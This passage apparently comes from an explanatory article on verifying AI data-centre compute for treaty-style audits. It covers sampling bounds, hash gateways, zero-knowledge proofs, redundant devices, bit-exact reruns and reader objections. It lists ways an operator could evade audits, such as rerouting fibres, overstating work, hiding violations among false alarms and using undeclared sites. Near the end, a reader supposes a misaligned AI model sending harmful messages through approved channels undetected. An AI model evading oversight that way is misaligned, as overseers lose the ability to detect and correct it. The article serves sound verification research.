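The audit room is riskier for the operator than the gateway is, because the auditor's programmable computers handle the model itself. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits there could matter. For example, the auditor's cluster could disagree on purpose, revealing up to one bit to people outside each time. At one disagreement a day, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take more than eight months. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before investigating the equipment.

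### What 300 clean checks establish

An auditor can't rerun everything a data centre does, but a clean random sample limits how much could be wrong with the rest. As with the random challenges to hashes, *n* checks all miss a share *p* of violations with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* for which this is still at least 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean checks, the auditor can be 95% confident that violations make up at most about 1% of the records.

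In a large data centre, even a small percentage allows many violations. The overview uses the example of a data centre with 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day:

| Clean checks in a day | Upper limit on the share of violations | Requests that could still violate the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 170 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 17 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5.1 million |

A limit of 0.1% could be good enough for a rule about large-scale use of computing power, but it is close to worthless for a rule against helping someone design a biological weapon. The auditor would need about 51 million clean checks every day to limit violations to 1,000 requests a day.

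The bound also depends on recording all the traffic, because it applies only to the records from which the auditor samples. If a tenth of the traffic leaves through an unmonitored cable, 300 clean checks are no evidence about that tenth. The auditor also has to choose records unpredictably, and each check has to detect any violation in the record. If checks detect only half of the violations, the bound after 300 clean checks is 2%.

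A job that sends nothing out of the building leaves no suspicious record to sample. To find such jobs, the auditor has to add up the declared work and check whether the chips had time for anything else. An operator can defeat this check by overstating how much work its chips did. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do so: claiming to have run the same job more often than it did, submitting code that includes unused calculations and then skipping them, and declaring a job whose output it can predict with less computation than running the model would take. They think the unused calculations would be the hardest to deal with.

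### Measuring what a rerun cannot explain

Another 2026 proposal at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, allows for inexact reruns. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also isolates the operator's computers and sends all their traffic through a device that records hashes for the auditor. The auditor then picks outputs at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well.

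This proposal measures how much of the output remains unexplained, whereas a hash can show only whether two pieces of data are identical. In information theory, an event with probability *q* carries log₂(1/*q*) bits of information. If the permitted computation gives a token a probability of one half, the token could carry one hidden bit. At a probability of 99%, it could carry about 0.0145 bits. With the 400 million tokens per second in Cankaya and colleagues' example, that would still total nearly 6 megabits per second. The auditor can compare the total with an agreed limit instead of treating every small mismatch as a failure, but the total will be comfortably small only if the predictions are extremely good.

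The proposal gives three ways to do the rerun without exposing the operator's secrets. The operator can do it on its own computer in an enclosed room that the auditor controls, or the auditor can do it on its own computer in an enclosed room that the operator controls. The operator can instead provide a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation gave a certain result and reveals nothing else about the computation. None of these requires either side to trust the other's hardware, but the first two still require both sides to inspect the room's walls and cables.

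Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a jointly trusted processor because the auditor could check them on its own computer. Cankaya calls them a "tentative plan B" because they still take a lot of computation to produce. In one published system, a single Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to limit violations to about 0.03%. A model 100 times as large would need about ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs, if proving time keeps growing as slowly with model size as it has in tests so far. Current proofs also work with whole numbers, while AI chips round their results at every step, so the proved calculation is not exactly the one the operator ran.

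### Two devices or three

Engineers in aviation, railways and spaceflight already run important calculations on several computers and compare the results, mainly to catch accidental faults. The comparison helps against a dishonest supplier only if the devices don't share a weakness, which is difficult to arrange when much of the world's electronics comes from the same few factories.

With two devices, one from each side, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which device is at fault. A third party's device could break the tie, but under majority rule the auditor's and third party's devices could together release the operator's secrets, and the operator's and third party's devices could together approve a false record. Cankaya prevents both by requiring all the devices to agree before anything leaves the audit room, so the operator's device alone can block a leak and the auditor's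 alone can block a false approval. The third device is mainly useful as evidence when investigating a disagreement. The drawback of requiring unanimity is that any single party can halt the audit.

Experience with such systems against hostile hardware is limited. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a prototype in which a small circuit repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic and holds back its output until the results agree. The circuit's description is only 3,543 lines long, short enough for formal verification, but everyone must trust that one circuit. Cankaya also cites SAFER PATH, a project that planned to spread a program over processors from different sources, but its prototype used 30 identical ones on a single FPGA. Neither project tested what happens when rival states each bring their own device.

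### What both sides still have to trust

These designs don't need a processor that both sides trust, but the two sides must jointly inspect the connections instead of the chips. If every connection follows the drawing, neither side can use a rigged chip to deceive the other for long. But if the operator reroutes one fibre so that traffic misses the splitter, the auditor's own processor will hash the wrong data even though it works correctly. Cankaya accepts that guards or cameras have to watch the cabling and the people who go near it at all times, and lists how to install the taps securely and supply them with power as an open problem.

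Each side also has to keep its own device trustworthy in the other's building, so random inspection and seals are still necessary. The auditor now uses them mainly to protect its own hash processor rather than to verify what is inside someone else's.

Taps deeper inside the data centre could catch undeclared work whose results never leave it, but they are harder to build. Cankaya estimates that optical taps on the links between AI chips would cost 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data centre, and they would have to sample the traffic because there is too much to record. Passive splitters don't work on copper cables, which connect the chips inside many of the newest racks. Google's largest groups of AI chips contain more than 9,000 processors, and Cankaya notes that an entire frontier training run could take place within one group without its traffic crossing a tap between groups.

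### Exact reruns and false alarms

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 when added from left to right, because each 4 is lost in rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. An AI chip adds millions of numbers, in an order that depends on the software and on how many requests the chip is handling at once. The answer to a request may therefore change slightly when someone reruns it under different conditions.

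*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, which Cankaya wrote in support of the overview's approach, argues that an auditor with the right information can exactly reproduce the answers that widely used software gives. The operator would have to record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips and the number of requests in each batch. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated exact emulation for one small model, Qwen3 4B, with a program that is not yet efficient.

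One commenter on the overview objected that exact replay works only if every software component permanently supports it, that some components are closed products, and that any update could break it. The commenter expected this to burden honest and dishonest work alike and to drive serious computing to unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replied that identical results are already normal when a trained model answers requests, and pointed to DeepSeek's latest model, whose developers had made it fully reproducible for their own reasons. The commenter accepted this for trained models but not for training, where each step depends on all the previous ones and an auditor can't easily check a few in isolation. Cankaya had told another reader that training is a different problem, and suggested starting with trained models and auditing new ones after they are finished.

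A second objection concerns rules about what people use a model for. Under the overview's proposal, AI programs would check the sampled requests at scale, and they would make mistakes. Two commenters argued that a cheating operator could keep its violations at about the rate of normal false alarms until the auditor got used to dismissing alarms. If 10,000 checks produce ten alarms and nobody can tell which are genuine, the 95% upper limit on violations is about 0.17%, or 29 million requests a day in the overview's example, compared with 0.03% if there are no alarms. The overview describes this danger but leaves the procedure for investigating alarms to a later version. Better classifiers would reduce the number of alarms, but somebody would still have to decide whether each remaining one was genuine.

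Another reader pointed out that the overview considers only human adversaries. A misaligned AI model could send harmful messages through approved channels, with genuine hashes and exact reruns, and the prospect of getting caught might not deter it.

### Data centres outside the perimeter

If a company spread one training run over several data centres, the traffic between them would be enormous, and an auditor could not easily tell whether some of it went to an unmonitored site. One commenter asked whether the proposal would have to forbid such runs. Cankaya suggested treating each site separately and recording randomly chosen fibres between sites, so that the operator could not predict which link the auditor would inspect. Cankaya expected the largest new data centres to make such arrangements mostly unnecessary.

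An undeclared data centre is a more serious problem, since it has no gateway. An operator with 200,000 monitored chips and another 20,000 in a building the auditor doesn't know about could pass every check. A commenter concluded that the parties would at minimum need a chip-tracking system that both trust, which would reintroduce joint trust at an earlier stage. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important and had to be solved first, but left it out of the proposal because the solutions seemed more political than technical.
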